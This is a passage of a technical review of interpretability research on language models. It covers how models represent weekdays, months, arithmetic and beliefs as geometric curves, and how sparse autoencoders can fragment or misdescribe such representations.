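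They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. In Mistral's fifth layer, the answer depended mainly on the angle. We would expect this equally if the model rotated around the circle to do the sum or if later layers only checked which of the seven days was closest. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) find that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states.

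### Adding in base ten

Rotation was a reasonable guess, because small networks trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, compute with circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this guess in Llama-3.1-8B and found a different method. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

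They first located where the model does the addition. For each quantity, they trained a small subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts would change the answer as expected. At the last token of the prompt, they could swap the month or the number of months separately up to the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, they could swap the result instead. The circle for the starting month was visible at the month's own token throughout, but no circle for the answer appeared reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The absence of an earlier circle for the answer is only suggestive, because the probe searched just five principal components and could have missed one elsewhere.

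Transplants between tasks are much stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues took the result from the prompt "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Across sums, this worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly by itself. They also inserted the result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, and the model produced 14 or 114. Transplants in this direction gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time. They also kept 9 and 21 distinct. Both numbers correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the model can't have stored the result on that circle.

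Feucht and colleagues also point to the model's mistakes. It answered every month question correctly if the sum stayed within the year, but only 55 per cent if the sum ran past December, whereas a rotation would treat the two cases alike. This argument is less secure, because Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right in the study by Engels and colleagues, and 78 of those run past December. The two studies used different prompts and versions of the model, and Engels and colleagues counted only valid months as possible answers. The difficulty with sums past December therefore isn't a fixed property of these models. In 63 per cent of the transplants that used month questions the model had got wrong, the correct sum was already there, so the error came in converting it to a month.

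The model does use circles to add, but not circles of weekdays or months. Probes trained on ordinary sums showed that it represents a result by its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit. The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of those in the layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86 per cent.

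Adjusting these circles also changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, which the probes were not trained on. But the adjustment had to be ten times the natural size, and it failed on some prompts. The weekday experiments also implied different numberings. The transplants made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while the adjustments worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

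The two sets of interventions are compatible because they apply to different stages. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the day's token, before the model copies it to the end of the prompt at about layers 15 to 17. Their results show that later layers read the day from the circle's plane, but those layers could read it from any arrangement that kept the seven days distinct. Only the addition needs the calendar's order, and it happens later, in base ten. The detailed account covers only one model and questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions such as how many months separate July from September, which a model could still answer by comparing positions on the calendar circle.

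## Points between the data: when a fitted curve is taken for a continuous concept

The weekday circle consists of seven observed positions. Researchers often draw a smooth ring through them and treat every point on it as a value of the concept. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might then be read as midnight, or as uncertainty about which of the two days a text refers to. The ring is not evidence that the points between days represent anything, because a smooth curve can pass through any seven points. Only experiments can show whether they do, and experiments on weekdays have found very little represented between the days.

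### Defining a representation manifold

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the years of a century and the number of years between them. A model represents each value as a direction in activation space, and the representation manifold is the set of these directions. They assume that nearby values have nearby directions and that no two values share a direction. These assumptions imply that the manifold has the same topology as the concept if the set of values is closed and bounded. A range of values then gives a curve, a cycle gives a loop, and m separate values give m separate points.

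Under this definition, the seven days of the week form seven points, not a ring. A ring would represent a different concept, position in the week, whose values include Monday at 6 pm. Fitting a ring to the seven points assumes that points all along the curve correspond to meaningful values, which Gupta and colleagues call the continuous manifold assumption.

Distances along the curve need the same premise. Suppose the cosine similarity between two nearby values is a smooth function g(d²) of the distance d between them, with g(0) = 1. The directions have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is

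2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

Each short step in the concept becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long in activation space. Adding up these steps gives the main theorem of Modell and colleagues, that lengths along the manifold are proportional to lengths in the concept. This argument applies between Monday and Tuesday only if the concept has values there. Years fit the argument better. In GPT-2, the order of the twentieth-century years along the curve had a rank correlation of more than 0.99 with their true order.

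### Drawing the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a weekday ring to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on questions such as what day comes four days after Monday:

1. They recorded the activations for all the questions and reduced them to 64 principal components.
2. They averaged the activations for each answer, which gave one point, or centroid, per day.
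3. They joined the centroids with a cubic spline, a chain of cubic curves whose slopes and curvatures match where they meet. For a cycle, the last piece leads back to the first centroid.

To steer the model, they replaced its activation with a point on the curve.

A spline of this kind passes through all seven centroids in whatever order the researcher lists them. Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest round trip through their own centroids visits the days in calendar order. This supports the order, but the method still determines the arcs between the days. If seven points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line between neighbours is 0.90 from the centre, while the midpoint of a circular arc is at 1. Both paths pass through all seven points, so the points alone can't show which is right.

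Decoding points from the curve doesn't necessarily show whether the concept is continuous. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts, samples points along such splines and steers a model with each one. The outputs should all be valid instances of the concept and together cover its full range. Seven separate states, one for each day, would meet both conditions if every point between two days decoded as the nearer one.

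### Smooth steering near the output

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their plots sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the activations for the day's name at layer 30. The activations for the early phrases lay nearer the previous day, and those for the late phrases lay nearer the next. The researchers took this as a sign that the model can place intermediate times on the circle, but they didn't compare the shifts with those from phrases unrelated to time.

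Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model at layer 28 of 32, at the position where it is about to answer. They moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps and recorded the probability of each day. Along the ring, probability passed in order from each day to its neighbour. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. They also drew a spline through the model's average output distributions for the seven answers and measured how far the steered outputs deviated from it. The total deviation was 0.34 for the ring and 0.93 for the straight line. The ring's advantage was similar for months, letters and ages.

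This is good evidence that the ring is a better route between distant days than a straight line, since the ring passes through the days in between. It is weaker evidence about the gaps between adjacent days, because the output curve is also a spline through seven points. In those gaps, the comparison is with another interpolated curve, not with outputs the model produces without steering.

Close to the output, a smooth shift in probability from one day to another is also almost guaranteed. At the last layer, the log odds between any two tokens change at a constant rate along a straight line. If the log odds of Monday over Tuesday fall from 4 to −4, Monday's share of the two days' probability is 98, 88, 50, 12 and 2 per cent at five evenly spaced points from start to end. After layer 28, only a few layers remain in which the model could turn a gradual change into a sudden one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders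 Capture Concept Manifolds?* also relies on steering between centroids to argue that such curves influence behaviour.

### Steering at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues moved the intervention to layer 2, near the start of the network. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, using 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation for the day's name and measured the effect at the full stop, at layer 28 in Llama and Mistral and layer 42 in GPT-2 XL. Arithmetic questions push a model to name a day, which could produce separate states. The seven day names receive 74 per cent of the probability at the answer to such questions, but only 2 per cent after these sentences.

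For a sentence about day s, the new activation is

x = a + σ(u) − c,

where a is the original activation, σ(u) is the point at position u on the ring, and c is the centroid for day s. As they moved around the ring at constant speed, Llama's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

The contrast also appeared on the arithmetic questions used by Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the day named in the question worked about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 and not at all by layer 22. Steering at the answer position never worked before layer 18. The smooth ring at layer 28 therefore represents the answer the model is about to give, not the day named in the question.

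Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the later activation changes in response to a tiny change in each number at layer 2. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, combines sensitivity in all directions into one number. Earlier studies had found that activations from ordinary inputs tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect. If so, low sensitivity suggests that an activation resembles ones the model normally produces.

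The norm had seven minima around Llama's ring, one at each weekday. They extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between weekdays than at the weekdays themselves.

| Direction of the small change | Llama | Mistral | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
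| Random, perpendicular to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Most of the effect is on movement along the ring. This is strong evidence of a staircase in Llama and Mistral, but the evidence that the gaps are unfamiliar to the models is weaker, because the overall norm rises by only 12 per cent in Llama and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows what causes the regions of low sensitivity, or whether they reliably identify normal activations.

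The staircase could also come from the vocabulary, because English has names for seven days and none for the points between them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a space before it) from Llama's output distribution. The total change in the output fell substantially, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens followed the same pattern. The unembedding vectors of the tokens that followed it most closely were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens were. The weekday names therefore amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

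This control deals with the output tokens, but the input also has only seven weekday names. At layer 2, an activation probably still mainly reflects which word the model has read. Separate states at that layer wouldn't rule out a continuous variable that later layers build from the context, so it matters whether any inputs produce activations in the gaps between the states.

### Looking for inputs in the gaps

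Time of day is the obvious candidate for what the points between days represent. If the ring ran continuously through the week, each day would cover about 51 degrees, and midnight would be about 26 degrees from midday. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shifts were at most 6.30 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

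Outside the weekday plane lay 99.8 per cent of the variation among the average activations for the hours, and the main clock-time direction was at 88 degrees to that plane. The angle is weak evidence by itself, because a random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would typically be at almost 89 degrees to any given plane. The small shifts around the ring are more informative, because we would expect large shifts if the ring were continuous.

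Steering gave the clearest result. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the average hour that Llama predicted. Moving the weekday's activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then took the difference between activations for "late" and "early" phrases, removed its component along the ring, and moved the activation the same distance in the remaining direction. This shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model could therefore use time information at that token, but not from the ring.

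The gaps could also represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. They read the activation at the full stop in layer 28. As the preference became more even, the activation stayed at about the same angle from the nearest day but moved towards the centre. At an even split, its average distance from the centre was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than when the sentence expressed certainty. When the preference shifted to the other day, most activations lined up with that day.

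Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages, gave the same pattern. But the two groups of activations were too close to separate cleanly for neighbouring days, which are the pairs on either side of a gap. The full stop is also a worse place to look than the weekday's name, because in natural text the researchers could hardly read the day from later tokens.

The last test used 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. About a third of them were used to find the weekday plane. In the rest, activations for the same day had a scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius. Neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so the gaps between them looked well filled.

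The researchers then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes any shift that the preceding text applies equally to all seven days, but not a rotation around the ring. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven distinct clusters appeared, so context had mostly moved the whole ring rather than moving days around it.

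The circle still reflects a real calendar order, which comes from word counts regardless of what lies between the data points. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to weekdays and note that a concept with a discrete set of values may be especially likely to form discrete states.

### Concepts with real intermediate values

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) argues that smooth interpolation makes sense for images, because light varies continuously, but not for tokens, because words are separate units. The simulated car that Wurgaft and colleagues studied fits this view, since it can be anywhere in its valley and every position has an image. But text can convey a quantity with many values even though its tokens are discrete.

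Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. They averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this good fit did not reveal the curve.

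Gurnee and colleagues then subtracted the average activation for a line's true count and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions, in three early layers, was enough to change where the model broke the line. They also found attention heads that rotate the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the line's width at a certain offset. These heads respond most strongly when the difference between the count and the width is in a particular range. A network may still not use a well-filled curve in some tasks, as *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* found for a model that compared numbers.

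Beliefs can also take intermediate values. Suppose a source repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit for ever, and a reader doesn't know where in the cycle it is. The three stages are equally likely at first. If the reader sees a 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random digit, because the random digit is 0 only half the time. The reader should then believe with probability 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next, and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. On a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the stage, this belief is a third of the way along one side. In general, if η lists the current probabilities of the hidden stages, seeing token x changes them to

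η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing x while moving from each stage to each other stage, and multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sources of this kind. For one source, the formula predicts that the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations reproduced the fractal, including on inputs not used to fit the map. The fractal emerged gradually during training. For another source, many different beliefs imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between the representations, taken from all layers together, matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

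The theory can also predict the number of dimensions, which researchers can check without fitting a map to labels. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined five independent sources into one stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five would need 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs would need 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in the activations fell to about 10.

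Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open-weight language models that had not been trained on such sources. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters, and linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. Part of that score was easy to reach, since activations from simpler sequences with little or no memory also scored surprisingly well for three of the four families of sources. For two families, however, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did.

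When Balcells and colleagues replaced a model's belief with one from another sequence, its predictions shifted to match. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. The interventions worked best in the last third of the layers, and the weekday results suggest caution about smooth responses there. Next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the model may have used only the part of the belief that determines those probabilities.

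Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared steering results with a known target in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from bell curves with different means, and the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. Halfway between 300 and 700, the model should predict numbers with a mean of 500 and an unchanged spread. Steering along a straight line made the spread much too large, while steering along the curve kept the output closer to the target. This steering, too, was at the last layer, so it gives little evidence about how earlier layers use the curve. They could also interpolate the probe vector for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400 without retraining, which is better evidence about the gaps between data points.

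*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that features covering different ranges of a single variable can span a triangle or a higher-dimensional simplex, just as features encoding a mixture of beliefs can, so the shape alone isn't enough to show that a model encodes beliefs. In its search of large language models, only one group of features passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

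### What would establish continuity

To show that a curve is continuous, researchers need inputs whose activations fall at the expected positions in the gaps between the data points. Steering into a gap must also make the model behave as it does on those inputs. Both tests are stronger if the intermediate values were not used to fit the curve. For character counts, researchers could fit a spline to the average activations for 10, 20, 30 and so on, then check whether activations for lines with 45 characters fall halfway between those for 40 and 50. Moving another line's activation to that point should make the model treat the line as 45 characters long. The intervention should come early enough that later layers can turn a gradual change into a step.

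A spline can pass through real activations even when the concept's values are discrete. Character counts are whole numbers, but Gurnee and colleagues' probes for the count had a typical error of five characters, which suggests that activations for neighbouring counts overlap. A spline between 42 and 43 therefore crosses a region that real inputs already fill, whereas a spline between Monday and Tuesday crosses a gap of a seventh of the ring.

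## Sparse autoencoders and the forms they can express

A researcher who fits a curve through labelled values has to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so researchers use SAEs to look for concepts that nobody has thought to test. But an SAE can describe an activation only as a sum of a few fixed directions. When a concept has another form, the SAE breaks it into pieces, and each piece can look like a separate concept.

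### What an encoder can pick out

The encoder of an SAE computes the feature strengths z = g(Wᵀx + b) from an activation x, where g sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder's reconstruction is Dz, and training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

where R(z) is usually the sum of the strengths and λ sets the weight of this penalty. This objective suits a network that has many more concepts than dimensions, activates few of them at once and adds their directions together.

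The choice of g adds another assumption. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common choices are projections, which move the encoder's raw output to the nearest point in a permitted set. ReLU permits any list without negative entries, so it turns (3, −1, 2) into (3, 0, 2). TopK also limits the number of nonzero entries to k, so with k = 1 it returns (3, 0, 0).

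A ReLU feature is active wherever wᵀx + b is positive, which is one side of a hyperplane. It can respond exclusively to one concept only if a hyperplane separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU, which adds a learned threshold, has the same limitation. A TopK feature must also be among the k largest, so it is active in a set of pyramid-shaped regions, which suits concepts that lie at different angles from the origin. Because TopK allows the same number of features for every activation, it also suits concepts that all span the same number of dimensions.

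Reading several features together helps in some cases. If "small", "medium" and "large" lie in that order along a line, no single ReLU feature can pick out "medium", but a feature for "larger than small" and one for "smaller than large" are both active only on "medium". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that such a combination exists exactly when the concept's convex hull contains no points from outside the concept. For example, if the activation for "wolf" lies inside the triangle formed by those for "dog", "cat" and "goldfish", any ReLU feature active on all three pets is also active on the wolf, however many features the SAE has.

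Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial data. In one experiment, the concepts were clusters of points in a plane. A straight line could separate a cluster far from the origin from the others, but not one closer in. The researchers scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. A feature that responds to the right cluster and two others of equal size would score 0.5, and three clusters did merge into one when the researchers grouped the points by their SAE codes.

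In the other experiment, five clusters spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in that cluster. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did better because they could activate more features for the larger clusters.

The researchers then built SpaDE, an SAE for data with both properties. It activates features according to the distance between the activation and a set of learned points. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first experiment and on four of ten image classes in activations from the vision model DINOv2. But it assumes that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes divided one cluster into two. Its success supports the argument that an SAE finds the concepts that its encoder suits, and Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best design for every purpose. All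 their tests also used concepts that exclude one another, such as image classes, whereas a sentence usually expresses many concepts at once.

### A circle cut into eight

Suppose a network represents the time of day on a circle of radius 1, and a TopK SAE has eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and uses one at a time. Each time of day activates the nearest direction with strength cos δ, where δ, the angle between them, is at most 22.5 degrees. The squared error, sin²δ, averages 0.05 around the circle, so the SAE explains 95 per cent of the variance.

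Each of the eight features is active for three hours of the day. A researcher reading the texts that activate them would find eight separate categories, such as "around midnight" and "around breakfast", with no sign that they are parts of a continuous cycle. Twenty-four directions would give hourly categories and explain 99.4 per cent of the variance. Rotating the original eight directions by 10 degrees would give different categories and explain exactly as much of the variance as before.

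The same circle can be described more simply with four directions, pointing up, down, left and right. With two active at a time, they can reconstruct every point exactly, and plotting their strengths would show the circle. But those strengths add up to 1.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the eight directions. A penalty on total strength therefore favours the categories, and the more directions the SAE has, the less accuracy it loses by using them.

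*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls the four-direction solution "capture", because a small fixed group of directions spans the whole curve. It calls the eight-direction solution "shattering", because each feature covers its own stretch. In "dilution", which lies between the two, many partly redundant features overlap along the curve, and no small group of them can rebuild it.

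On artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, TopK SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when k, the number of active features, was about four. With a smaller k they shattered the shapes, and with a larger k they diluted them. A researcher could therefore have reported different kinds of unit from the same data just by changing k.

The same study trained five designs of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. On average, they needed many more features to rebuild a curve than the curve had dimensions, which indicates dilution. Most SAEs represented years with some features for the last digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example from temperature, where one feature is labelled "Cold weather and its effects"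 and another covers extreme heat. Each label is accurate, but a reader could not tell from either label that the two features lie on one scale.

The curve is still present in the reconstructed activations, so the distortion comes from interpreting the features one at a time. A separate feature for each value may sometimes be a better description than a curve. When Gupta and colleagues steered between weekdays, the days behaved more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. But an SAE that assigns one feature to each day can't show whether the days are separate, because it could do the same to a continuous circle.

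### Splitting and absorption

Hierarchies cause a similar problem. Suppose a network represents any animal by adding a unit vector a, and a dog by also adding a perpendicular unit vector b. The natural dictionary has one feature for "animal" and one for "dog". Both are active on text about dogs, with a total strength of 2.

An alternative dictionary keeps the animal feature but points the dog feature along a + b. The dog feature can then reconstruct a dog alone, at strength 1.41, and the animal feature can stay inactive on dogs if its encoder subtracts b from a. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the alternative activates fewer features and has a smaller penalty. Researchers call this feature absorption because the dog feature now represents part of what the animal feature used to represent. Using the remaining animal feature as a detector would miss every dog.

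With a larger dictionary, the SAE can replace an "animal" feature with separate features for dogs, cats and horses, and then replace the "dog" feature with features for individual breeds. This is called feature splitting, and it divides a category much as the extra directions divided the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* finds that SAEs cut curves too finely and connects this to earlier work on splitting, including *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), which extracted SAE features from a one-layer transformer. If the features get finer whenever the dictionary grows, the number of features is weak evidence of how many concepts the network has.

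Splitting doesn't always fix features that respond to too much, either. Zhang and colleagues point out that a child category may be impossible to separate from the rest of its parent category, as in the example of the pets and the wolf.

The number of active features matters, as does the size of the dictionary. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. They measured how often a feature active on a text stayed active when the text was paraphrased. The table gives the averages for rare features, those active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs.

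| Setting varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features: 32, 64, 128 | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Dictionary size: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

Raising k, the number of features allowed to be active, made rare features less stable, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Raising k also reduced the reconstruction error in the largest dictionary from 1.35 to 0.89, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction error would have chosen the least stable features. Huang and colleagues trace the losses to the cutoff between selected and rejected features. Features just above the cutoff disappeared in 94.1 per cent of paraphrases, compared with 0.6 per cent for those furthest above it. Some losses may be legitimate, since a feature that responds to a particular word should stop activating when a paraphrase removes that word.

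### Random dictionaries and random networks

Even when a network consists of sparse, additive directions, an SAE may not find them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent, so the data contained enough information to recover nearly all of them.

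In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, particularly for rare concepts.

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the encoder. Another fixed the encoder's weights and trained the decoder. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

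| Score | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a feature's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second score, a language model wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the feature. Half of the new passages did, so guessing would score 0.5.

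The soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction that training pushes it towards. By comparison, two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE's high scores therefore don't show that the ordinary SAE learned nothing.

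Fixing the decoder completely is a stricter test, and here trained directions are clearly better. With the decoder fixed, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 at the same sparsity, and success at changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

In the concept-prediction test, however, the fixed random decoder matched the trained SAE, with both scoring 0.70 at 225 active features. This test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, so some are likely to do well by chance. All the baselines also use activations from a trained language model, and those activations contain information about the concepts whatever directions the SAE uses. The fact-changing test has a related weakness because it trains a mask to choose which features to edit, and the mask can make up for a poor dictionary.

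The complementary test trains the SAE as usual, but on a randomised language model. Thomas Heap and colleagues ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), and their SAEs still produced interpretable features. As with linear probes on untrained networks, random word vectors may be enough to produce this result. An SAE can learn a feature for a single word, and a description of that feature will predict its activity very well.

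Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not an overall judgment of SAEs. Some SAE findings are also hard to obtain from a random dictionary. For example, Engels and colleagues found their calendar circles by grouping similar SAE directions, but tens of thousands of random directions in a space of this size would contain almost no similar pairs.

None of the four scores tests whether a feature has the right form. The eight features for the time of day would reconstruct well, have accurate descriptions and predict the hour. Combining scores may not help, because Chiaburu and colleagues found that standard measures of interpretability for image SAEs don't correlate with one another or with a score based on feature descriptions.

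### Groups of features

One response is to keep the SAE but interpret its features in groups. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* finds the groups from which features are active together. It records each feature as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fits an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Features with strong couplings of either sign go into the same group.

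In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings clearly separated the three concepts, but the cosines between the features' directions did not. The reason applies beyond this test. Two features that cover different stretches of a curve may point in quite different directions, so a search for similar directions, like the one by Engels and colleagues, can fail to group them. When applied to all the features of an SAE, the method also found an unexpected group that tracks measurement error in scientific text.

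The couplings show which features belong together but not necessarily what shape they form. In the time-of-day example, only one of the eight features is active at a time, so they all exclude one another, as eight unordered categories would. To see the circle, a researcher has to plot the activations in the space that the eight directions span, and shapes read from plots can be misleading.

The approach assumes that an activation is a sum of points, each taken from one of many curves or surfaces. The linear hypothesis is the special case in which each curve is a straight ray. The study doesn't claim that real networks satisfy this broader assumption. It calls grouping SAE features "a workaround, not a solution", because features that respond to several things blur the couplings.

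### Regions around landmarks

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes representing concepts as regions instead of directions. The researchers trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2. With eight features active per image patch, it explained more than 88 per cent of the variance. But the learned directions were much less perpendicular than the linear hypothesis predicts, and some formed pairs that pointed opposite ways along one axis. Within a single image, the activations formed a connected, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed positional information.

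Their alternative is the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, which treats an activation as a sum of weighted averages, one for each of several sets of landmarks. For example, an image patch might lie near "rabbit" among the animal landmarks, near "brown" among the colours and near "fluffy" among the textures. The weights in each average are positive and add up to 1, so the possible averages for each set fill a polytope. The set of all possible sums of points from these polytopes, taking one point from each, is called a Minkowski sum. A concept is then a bounded region around a landmark, so moving further along the rabbit direction would eventually leave the region instead of representing "rabbit" ever more strongly.

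The architecture gives this some support. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. But this is true of any transformer, including an untrained one, so it doesn't show that the corners are meaningful. The averaged vectors also change from image to image, whereas the hypothesis requires landmarks that recur.

Some of the geometric evidence may also depend on the SAE. To make the features more stable between training runs, Fel and colleagues required each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. If the activations share a component, their averages will share it too, which makes the directions less perpendicular.

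Even a perfectly measured shape may not determine the landmarks. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, one upside down relative to the other, and also of three line segments. The same activations could therefore represent two concepts with three landmarks each or three concepts that each vary along a straight line. Choosing between these interpretations requires other evidence, such as whether the network can change one proposed concept independently of the others.

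### Individual neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that this impression was mostly mistaken. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

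Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A similar project he started in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. He warns that the new figures depend on the cutoff below which weak activations are ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

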